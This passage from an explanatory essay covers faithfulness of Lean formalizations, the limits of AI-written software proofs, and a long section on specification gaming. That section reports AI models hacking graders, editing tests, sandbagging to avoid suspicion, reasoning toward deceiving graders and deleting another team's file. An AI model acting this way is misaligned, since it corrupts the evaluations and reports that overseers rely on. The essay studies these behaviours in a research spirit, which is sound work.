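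One mismatched case is a theorem about sums of random steps. The original assumes that each step averages zero, given everything known beforehand. The Lean version also required each step's value to be known in advance. A known value equals its own average, so every step had to be zero. The Lean theorem was correct, but it applied only to this trivial case. A developer later repaired it in a change titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS".

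OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best, judging 83% of cases correctly. Always answering "mismatched" would have scored 56%. With a short prompt, the model caught 81% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected 12 of the 86 faithful statements for which it gave a usable answer. With a more structured prompt, it caught 93% of the mismatches but wrongly rejected 39 of 85 faithful statements.

Qiu and colleagues searched for cases where somebody had repaired something, so their 56% does not estimate how common mismatches are. How useful the model would be as a reviewer elsewhere depends on how common they are there. Suppose the same error rates applied to 100 statements of which 14 were unfaithful, as in DeepMind's audit. With the short prompt, the model would catch about 11 of the 14 but also reject about 12 faithful statements. With the structured prompt, it would catch 13 but reject about 39 faithful ones.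 With either prompt, a person would still need to examine every rejection.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the labels, and a human annotator judged the cases it was uncertain about. The labels could therefore still contain mistakes that Astra made confidently. A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol rightly rejected a statement about a cryptographic protocol, but dismissed the actual fault by claiming that the number systems the statement allowed always have a form of subtraction. The two-element system in which 1 + 1 = 1 is a counterexample, because nothing added to 1 gives 0.

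### 722 manuscripts

AI systems now write proofs far faster than people can examine the statements. In October 2026, OpenAI published a broad range of results from an internal model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

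Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One such paper gives Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, as its main result. The main statement in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem. Qiu and colleagues describe another case, in which a manuscript's theorem concerns a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits that condition. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation of the code.

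The post recommends first asking whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and then checking, among other things, that the code compiles. As of November, nobody had done these checks systematically for the whole release, though the post gives no reason to expect them to fail. For many theorems, an expert can compare the statements quickly. Stating others requires definitions that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, doesn't yet contain. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib just for the statement.

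The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The author considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof does rule out definitions that wrongly left a group off the list, because the theorem would then have been false and unprovable. But a definition that was too broad would only have made the list longer, and the theorem would still have been provable.

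In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven mathematicians who work with Lean respond to calls to translate all of mathematics into formal language as fast as possible. They support the aim but warn that a poorly organised effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

### What a software proof covers

In proofs about programs, the specification takes the place of the theorem statement. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a failure.

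Nobody had to write 123 specifications from nothing. According to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automatic process turned the existing tests into formal specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the bounds. Put together, the claim is roughly this:

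The compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, when it runs on a modelled RISC-V processor in a modelled Linux environment. This holds for each of 239 places where a test feeds input into a library, and for every input smaller than 64 MB.

An assertion is a condition that the programmer tells the program to check as it runs. The proofs cover every input within the bound, not just the ones somebody tries in a test. They were also useful in practice. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let data overflow the memory set aside for it. The proofs are about 180 million lines long and are written in Rocq, another proof checker.

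A library that decoded every picture as a black square would satisfy the specification, unless the test contained an assertion about the picture. The claim doesn't cover functions that the tests never reach, inputs of 64 MB or more, or the same source code compiled for a different type of processor. It also depends on the models of the processor and Linux being accurate. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about one complete program on x86, a type of processor that is more common and harder to model.

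Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression method, conforms to the published standard RFC 1950. That specification covers what the program computes, not only whether it crashes, so it rules out the black-square type of failure. But somebody has to check that the formal version of the standard matches the document.

Earlier verified software suggests that such proofs are reliable within their limits. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which draws on a decade of work on cryptographic libraries, reports that large verified components stayed free of bugs, while bugs repeatedly appeared in the unverified code around them. But users may not know where those limits are. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly. After a bug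 came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Naming the property and the bounds, as one can for the 123 libraries, is more informative.

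### Remedies

Human review is the main safeguard. Every addition to the DeepMind collection needs a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and outside experts examined the first set of problems before its release. The audit still found at least 14 unfaithful statements in 100, so such review misses many mistakes. Review also becomes less practical when a statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions.

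Test lemmas automate some of this checking. A test lemma is a simple fact that should hold if a definition is right. For the definition of a polynomial with only odd coefficients, a test lemma could state that x + 1 is an example. Its proof would fail under the faulty definition, because the coefficient of x² in x + 1 is 0, which is even. The collection contains 2,144 test statements, and 98% of them have proofs. Test lemmas catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, and they usually check a definition, not whether the conjecture uses it correctly.

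Shared definitions let many projects benefit from the same careful review. When Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib. Readers then didn't have to search 13 million lines of AI-written code for a mistake like the one with zero. But a mistake in a shared definition affects everyone who uses it. Definitions also change, so the same text can come to mean something different. DeepMind's researchers therefore keep frozen versions of their collection for comparing AI systems.

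It also helps if somebody else writes the statement before the proof exists, because a prover that isn't allowed to change the statement can't weaken it. The original writer may still have made a mistake. In 2026, formal proofs against statements already in the DeepMind collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, two long-standing questions in algebra and geometry. OpenAI also used the collection's statement for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and changed only technical details such as names and notation.

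Two people or AI systems can also formalize the same claim independently and then try to prove the two versions equivalent. If the versions differ in meaning, no proof of equivalence exists, and a failed attempt may reveal where they differ. The DeepMind collection encourages several versions of a problem in order to record different readings of an ambiguous text. A proof of equivalence is weaker evidence that the formalizations are correct if both writers followed the same faulty source, as they could easily have done with Problem 728.

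A new version that disagrees with the reference isn't always wrong. ScienceToStartup summarises a test in which Claude wrote specifications for programming problems in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark. The researchers judged 98.8% of the specifications arguably valid. CLEVER's own scoring, which checks for a match with a reference specification, accepted 81.3% on the part of the benchmark that was itself correct. Somebody had to read the specifications that didn't match and decide which version fit the intended problem.

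## What do AI systems do when their stated goal permits unintended solutions?

A faulty specification causes harm only when something satisfies it in an unwanted way. AlphaProof found the trivial answer to a misstated Erdős problem because it was searching for any proof that Lean would accept. Other AI systems also search or train for a high score and can end up with whatever behaviour earns one.

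### High scores for unwanted behaviour

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as behaviour that scores well under a specification but isn't what the specification's author wanted. Many researchers call this reward hacking. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards.

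*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case from 2016. Researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it with the game's own points, some of which came from collecting power-ups. They wanted the boat to follow the track, but it went round in circles collecting power-ups. In a case from 2002, an automated search was supposed to design an electronic circuit that generated its own oscillating signal, but it produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

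### Code that fools the scoring program

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar behaviour in much more capable AI systems, mainly OpenAI's o3. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had tested its programming and AI research tasks on people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear and cheating was difficult.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. A scoring program timed o3's program and compared its output with the correct answer. o3's program found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it. It also switched off a step that the timer relied on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 redefined the test for equality so that any comparison came out true. In a third, it replaced the function that judged its answers with one that always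 reported success.

METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on the HCAST tasks, though it may have missed some cases. On RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, and on one task every run eventually included it. One possible reason is that o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. Those tasks may also have been harder. An AI system's rate of cheating can therefore be very different on different sets of tasks.

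People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them.

### Tests that contradict the written task

METR's staff had to read the AI systems' code to decide which high scores were legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making legitimate success impossible. It takes programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects, and changes the tests so that they contradict the written task.

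Suppose the task is to write a function f for which f(2) = 4. In the "one-off" version, a test requires f(2) = 5. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. The AI models had instructions to put the written task first and not to change the tests. Since no program can both satisfy the written task and pass the tests, every pass is a case of specification gaming.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some AI models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or returned an object that counted as equal to everything. A few wrote functions that counted how often they had run, so they could return 4 the first time and 5 the second.

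The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems in LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting tasks under loose instructions, but on 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. With the same strict instructions, o3 still cheated on 33%. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench. When Zhong and colleagues let the AI models hand a faulty task back to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. This suggests that these models often cheated because they had no acceptable way to give up. The option reduced cheating much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

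Programming tests are unusually easy to fool, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues included five settings, out of eight, that don't involve programming. In one, an AI model handles customer service and must send every customer a link for rating the conversation. It games the specification if it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In a data-entry task, one of the files that should contain instructions is empty, and the checking program tests only the format of each answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that wasn't there. Every leading AI model in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4, from xAI, did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often.

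### Training and the preferences of the grader

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning encourages specification gaming by comparing four pairs of AI models. The second model in each pair was made by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the second model gamed specifications more often than the first, at rates 32% to 170% higher. Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

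Training could also change what an AI model is aiming at. An AI model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards, where the grader is the automatic process that scores its output in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both behave in the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what an AI model believed about its grader:

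1. They trained one copy of the AI model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. According to these, the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning any preferences. If each copy uses the style it believes the grader prefers, the AI model is following the grader and not the users.

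They used documents because an AI model may recognise a preference stated in the task itself as a test, and behave accordingly.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to four stages of a training run for o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. The trend toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

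In a further experiment, on honesty, the AI model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other set reversed these preferences.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
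|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late stage was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. The released o3 also had safety training, so these percentages don't describe its behavior.

### Rates of cheating since 2025

In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public AI model that METR (2026) had tested with its ReAct harness, the software that lets an AI model act as an agent. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on whether METR counted exploits as failures or successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test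 Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that it ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270.

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a comparison based on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the specification in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent whose task was to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

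METR and Gray Swan used different tasks and definitions, so their figures don't show how far the rate of cheating fell between June and December. The figures do count against the idea that cheating must increase with ability, because one of the most capable AI models available cheated least on Gray Swan's test. Zhong and colleagues had found in 2025 that more capable models generally cheated more.

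Low rates can also mean cheating has become harder to detect. METR warned in 2025 that if the blatant cases disappeared, testers would have to look more carefully, because an AI system trained against a detector may learn to cheat in ways the detector misses.

### Do AI systems know that they are departing from intent?

The CoastRunners system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that its designers wanted a race. Today's AI models can describe what their users want in some detail. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics-processor task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it consistently answered that its exploits fit what the user wanted.

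o3's answer afterwards shows that it could recognise the mismatch, but not that it considered the mismatch while working. METR's tests with different prompts come closer to showing that. METR added four different instructions to one of its tasks, including requests to solve it in the intended way and not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The requests had almost no effect on how often o3 planned an exploit. In another version, METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs.

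An AI model might also treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. This is most plausible in cybersecurity, where breaking into a system is often the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 AI models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, using three sets of instructions that stated the rules with increasing force. When the instructions contained no warning, 37.1% of the successes came from cheating, such as finding a published solution on the internet. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so many AI models had probably been unsure of the rules or indifferent to unstated ones. But eight still achieved some of their successes by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions than without them.

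Some AI models have written down the conflict before acting. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, the late stage of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership objected to deception, reasoned that the grader would fail an honest admission, called its plan "explicit deception", and carried it out. They chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. They also cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Mythos, which gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Hiding an exploit like this requires some idea of what a person would object to.

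An AI model can take actions aimed at the grader without mentioning the grader's wishes in its written reasoning. In tests designed to reveal a preference for the grader, two stages of o3 mentioned the grader's wishes in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Measurements of a model's internal activity may detect some of what the written reasoning omits. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found different internal patterns in Claude Fable 5 depending on how easy its training environment was to exploit. Suppressing the pattern associated with the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the model was using this information.

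### A correct specification and the wrong goal

An AI system can also learn an unwanted goal from a correct specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a three-dimensional simulated world. It receives a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each wrong one. The order changes each round, but during training another player, the expert, knows it. The agent learned to follow the expert and usually visited the spheres in the correct order on its first attempt.

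The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it could have noticed the first penalty and started exploring, but it kept following the anti-expert and receiving penalties. The goals "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other player" had led to the same behaviour throughout training, and the agent had learned something closer to the second.

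Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation, including those it needs for the intended goal, but uses them to pursue a different goal that also fit the training cases. When they turned an agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. They don't count that as goal misgeneralization, because the agent was no longer pursuing any goal competently.

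The score usually distinguishes the two problems. The CoastRunners boat earned many points, so its designers needed a different reward. The agent that followed the anti-expert lost points, so its reward function was already correct and it needed more varied training. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, agents had to collect apples and could pick up shields for protection from the monsters chasing them. An agent trained only on 25-step rounds, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but an agent trained on 100-step rounds did not.

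METR points out that AI models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. When o3 cheated on them, it was probably carrying over a habit that had earned rewards in training. If a grader rewards cheating even occasionally, a model may learn the goal of satisfying graders and pursue it even where doing so earns no reward.

### When is it safe to optimise a substitute for the true goal?

Designers often can't write down the reward function they really want, so they use a proxy, a simpler reward that stands in for it. Skalse and colleagues asked when improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let J(π) be the total reward expected from policy π, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions, 1 and 2, are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

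J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement under the first reward function and a step backwards under the second.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner prefers the latter. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either definitely cleans or definitely doesn't clean each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, then averages 1/2 both on the proxy and in value to the owner, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

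Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally in environments with finitely many states and actions, for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The available policies must also include an open set, which roughly means that, for some policy, every slight change to its action probabilities gives another available policy. Under these conditions, a proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in exactly the same order or at least one of them rates all policies as equally good.

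The proof uses the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore has a direction in the space of possible counts in which its total rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one total and lowers the other, and an open set of policies leaves room to take that step. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this, since those also include an open set.

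Finite sets of policies, such as those that never act at random, are an exception. Skalse and colleagues argued that for any true reward, some unhackable proxy ranks these policies differently without being indifferent to all of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that prefers one of them either agrees with the true preference or reverses it. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents with a correct reward but an inaccurate model of how their actions affect the world. On large sets of policies, such a model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, and restricting the agent to finitely many policies doesn't always make this avoidable.

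These theorems show that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though the robot is very unlikely to find that policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore uses a looser definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as the behaviour a designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a worse true result than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short journeys when cars drive normally, but optimising average speed alone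 broke the correlation and made journeys longer. The paper proves that a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy puts a lower bound on the change in true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger.

Without such a penalty, the amount of optimisation matters. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain ways of choosing among an AI model's outputs, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. It may rise up to a threshold and then fall. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate such a threshold in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimisation. Their claim about locating the threshold is plausible where the true reward is hard to measure, though checking samples of the output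 could show when results start to get worse. Whether developers need a limit depends on how bad the results would be past the threshold, and a proof that the proxy is imperfect doesn't show that.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes measuring how catastrophic an agent's results are by comparing them with the value of not using the agent at all and the value of a world that develops without any connection to what people want. In the paper's example, a small grid on which people have already moved things towards a state they like, these values are about 7.8 and 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefit, so the result is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase also does worse than no robot, but only by a tiny fraction of the difference between the two values.

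## Is specification gaming the same problem as a nonstandard model?

In both cases, somebody writes down conditions and something unintended satisfies them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. The robot could earn it by cleaning the office or by closing its eyes. Skalse and colleagues mention a real robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the program scoring it. If we write a small version of the cleaning example as axioms, we can compare it with arithmetic point by point.

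### A clean room and a covered camera

Suppose a floor has two spots, left and right, and a camera watches both. Dirty(x) means that spot x is dirty, Blocked(x) means that something blocks the camera's view of x, and Shows(x) means that the camera's picture shows dirt at x. One axiom describes how the camera works, and the other is the condition that earns the reward:

1. ∀x (Shows(x) ↔ (Dirty(x) ∧ ¬Blocked(x))). The picture shows dirt at exactly those spots that are dirty and in view.
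2. ∀x ¬Shows(x). The picture shows no dirt.

Here are two structures whose only objects are the two spots:

| Predicate | Clean room | Covered camera |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty | neither spot | both spots |
| Blocked | neither spot | both spots |
| Shows | neither spot | neither spot |

Both axioms are true in both structures. The clean room has no dirt to show, and in the other room the cover hides the dirt. But the sentence the designer cares about, ∀x ¬Dirty(x), is true only in the clean room, so the axioms don't imply it. Similarly, if PA is consistent, it doesn't imply Con(PA), which is true in the standard model and false in some others.

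The covered camera therefore fits the definition of a model of the designer's axioms, though an unintended one. The two cases still differ in what the structures represent and in how a system might bring one of them about, which the definition doesn't cover.

### Changing the world or changing the words

A structure can represent either a different possible state of the world, with every word keeping its meaning, or a different interpretation of the words, with the world unchanged. The covered camera is a different state of the world. When the robot covers the lens, axiom 2 becomes true in the actual world, as the designer would read it. The designer mistakenly thought that making the axiom true would be enough.

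Numbers have no alternative states, so nobody can make an ordinary number encode a proof of 0 = 1. A model of PA + ¬Con(PA) makes "some number encodes such a proof" true only because "some number" also covers the model's extra objects. As ordinarily read, the sentence is false. So the robot's goal is true but isn't what the designer wanted, while the theory's theorem is true only on an unintended reading. The swap of cats and cherries also changes the reading, so in this respect it is closer to the arithmetic case than to the robot.

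Software complicates this distinction, because a program can change what a symbol means. In one of METR's tasks, o3 redefined the equality test, so "equal" no longer meant equal. A symbol can also have the wrong meaning from the start. If a trained image classifier decides what counts as dirt, "dirty" may in effect mean "darker than the surrounding floor". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists goals that depend on learned concepts as a separate source of reward hacking. Both are reinterpretations, but a computer applies these meanings to ordinary objects.

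The robot might also leave the lens clear and edit the picture. Then the spots are dirty and in view, but the picture shows no dirt. Axiom 1 is now false, so the actual world isn't a model of the designer's axioms. The robot still earns its reward, because the reward program checks only axiom 2. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that even an abstract reward has to be computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or a set of transistors, where a capable agent could tamper with it. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering, if the state it scores includes the effects of tampering. Here, the reward program would need information about whether the floor is really dirty, which the camera was meant to provide.

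### Adding one more axiom

The designer can exclude the covered camera with a third axiom, ∀x ¬Blocked(x). If some spot were dirty, it would be in view by axiom 3, so the picture would show dirt there by axiom 1, which contradicts axiom 2. "No spot is dirty" is therefore true in every model of the three axioms, however many spots it has. Adding true first-order axioms to arithmetic can't exclude extra numbers in the same way, because even the set of all true first-order sentences has models that contain them.

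The actual robot is harder to fix than the axioms, because something has to detect whether its view is blocked, and the robot may be able to fool that detector too. Changing the reward can also create new problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers rewarding the robot for each mess it cleans up, which would give it a reason to make messes. Rewarding it for using cleaning supplies could lead it to pour bleach down the drain. Capping the reward doesn't help either, because a robot that closes its eyes gets only the normal reward for a clean office, which the cap would have to allow.

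It is a theorem of logic that no list of axioms for arithmetic can exclude every nonstandard number. There is no such proof that repairs to the robot's reward function must fail, even if a series of failed repairs may look similar. In fact, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reports that there is always a reward function, based on the robot's actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true goal. But this function often depends on the robot's history in such complicated ways that it is too hard to use.

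### If the world is finite

One first-order sentence is enough to describe any finite structure up to relabelling, as Dawar (1996) explains in *Model Theory on Finite Structures*. For the clean room, the sentence is

∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ ¬Dirty(x) ∧ ¬Dirty(y) ∧ ¬Blocked(x) ∧ ¬Blocked(y) ∧ ¬Shows(x) ∧ ¬Shows(y) ∧ ∀z (z = x ∨ z = y))

Any structure in which this is true has exactly two objects, and none of the three predicates applies to either, so relabelling the objects gives the clean room. The method is to list every object and every basic fact about them, then add that there is nothing else, but for the ordinary numbers the list would never end.

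The compactness theorem, which produced the nonstandard number c, also fails if we allow only finite models. Dawar considers the sentences "there are at least two objects", "there are at least three objects" and so on. Every finite part of this list has a finite model, but the whole list doesn't.

In a finite world, then, a designer faces other difficulties, one of which is limited vocabulary. If the language contained only the predicate Shows, the clean room and the covered camera would be the same structure, with two spots and no dirt in the picture. No sentence in that language, however long, could distinguish them, even in second-order logic. A reward program that receives only the current picture can't distinguish them either.

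Another difficulty is that descriptions can be long. In *Logical complexity of graphs*, Pikhurko and Verbitsky (2010) study descriptions of graphs, which consist of points and lines joining pairs of them. The general method produces a sentence whose length grows with the square of the number of points. For 1,000 points, the sentence has to specify whether a line joins each of 499,500 pairs. Many graphs have shorter descriptions. But if lines join every pair of n points, the sentence needs n + 1 variables, because n variables aren't enough to distinguish n points from n + 1.

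A designer rarely wants one exact arrangement, though. The short sentence "No spot is dirty" covers every clean room, whatever its size. Not every goal can be stated so briefly. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) treats a formal specification as a program that checks whether other programs are acceptable. It reports a conjecture that for many tasks, any such program would need at least a million lines of code, and adds that for some tasks, such as content moderation, people can't agree on what the specification should be.

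The choice of logic matters too. Dawar proves that no first-order sentence is true of exactly those finite graphs in which every point can be reached from every other. A short program can easily test for this property. A designer who wants the robot to keep every part of a house accessible therefore needs a language richer than first-order logic, or a limit on the size of the house.

It can also be hard to tell whether any unintended structures remain. The designer could ask whether the axioms have a finite model in which some spot is dirty. A program that checks all finite structures in order of size will find such a model if there is one. If there isn't, the search may never end, and the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide for every sentence whether it has a finite model. A limit on size makes the search finite, but it may still take far too long.

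### What an optimiser adds

By Tennenbaum's theorem, no program can do addition in a countable nonstandard model of PA. A gamed solution, by contrast, does harm only if some system can carry it out, and covering a camera is easy. People can therefore discover gaming by testing the system, although no inspection could turn up a nonstandard number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue", mentions a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. It recommends recording measures of the real task separately from the reward used in training. In the camera example, a person could inspect the floor.

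The robot's training also pushes it towards the unintended solution. Suppose that over one hour it earns a point for every minute in which the picture shows no dirt. A robot that takes 20 minutes to mop the floor earns 40 points, while one that takes a minute to cover the camera earns 59. Once the robot has tried covering the camera, training for a higher score will make it more likely to do so again. A robot that can't reach the camera has to clean to earn points. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

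Logic has no counterpart to the optimiser's search. A theory has all its models, and no process selects one. The theory proves a sentence only if the sentence is true in every model, so an unintended model can only reduce what it proves. But an optimiser needs just one achievable state that satisfies its goal, so each unintended model that describes such a state gives it another way to succeed.

Weak axioms therefore have opposite effects in the two cases. A theorem prover can't prove from axioms 1 and 2 that the room is clean, which is the correct result. Likewise, having nonstandard models doesn't make PA prove anything false. But a robot that only has to make axioms 1 and 2 true can leave the room dirty.

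### Five kinds of failure

A system can depart from what its designer wanted in several ways, and they call for different repairs:

| Failure | Example | Is the stated goal true, as its author would read it? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete axioms | The robot covers the camera | Yes, but the room is dirty | Add the missing condition |
| Wrong axioms | The designer assumes that the picture shows all dirt in view, but the robot edits the picture | Yes, but the assumption about the camera is false | Correct the assumption or protect the camera |
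| Reinterpreted words | A classifier treats dark patches as dirt, and the robot bleaches them without cleaning | Only in the classifier's sense of "dirty" | Test the concept on unusual cases |
| A wrong learned goal | The reward is correct, but the robot has learned to follow a human cleaner and keeps following when the person stops cleaning | No | Train in more varied situations |
| Nonstandard numbers | A theory proves that the room will be clean some day, but in its models this happens only on a nonstandard day | No | Set a deadline or remove the false axiom |

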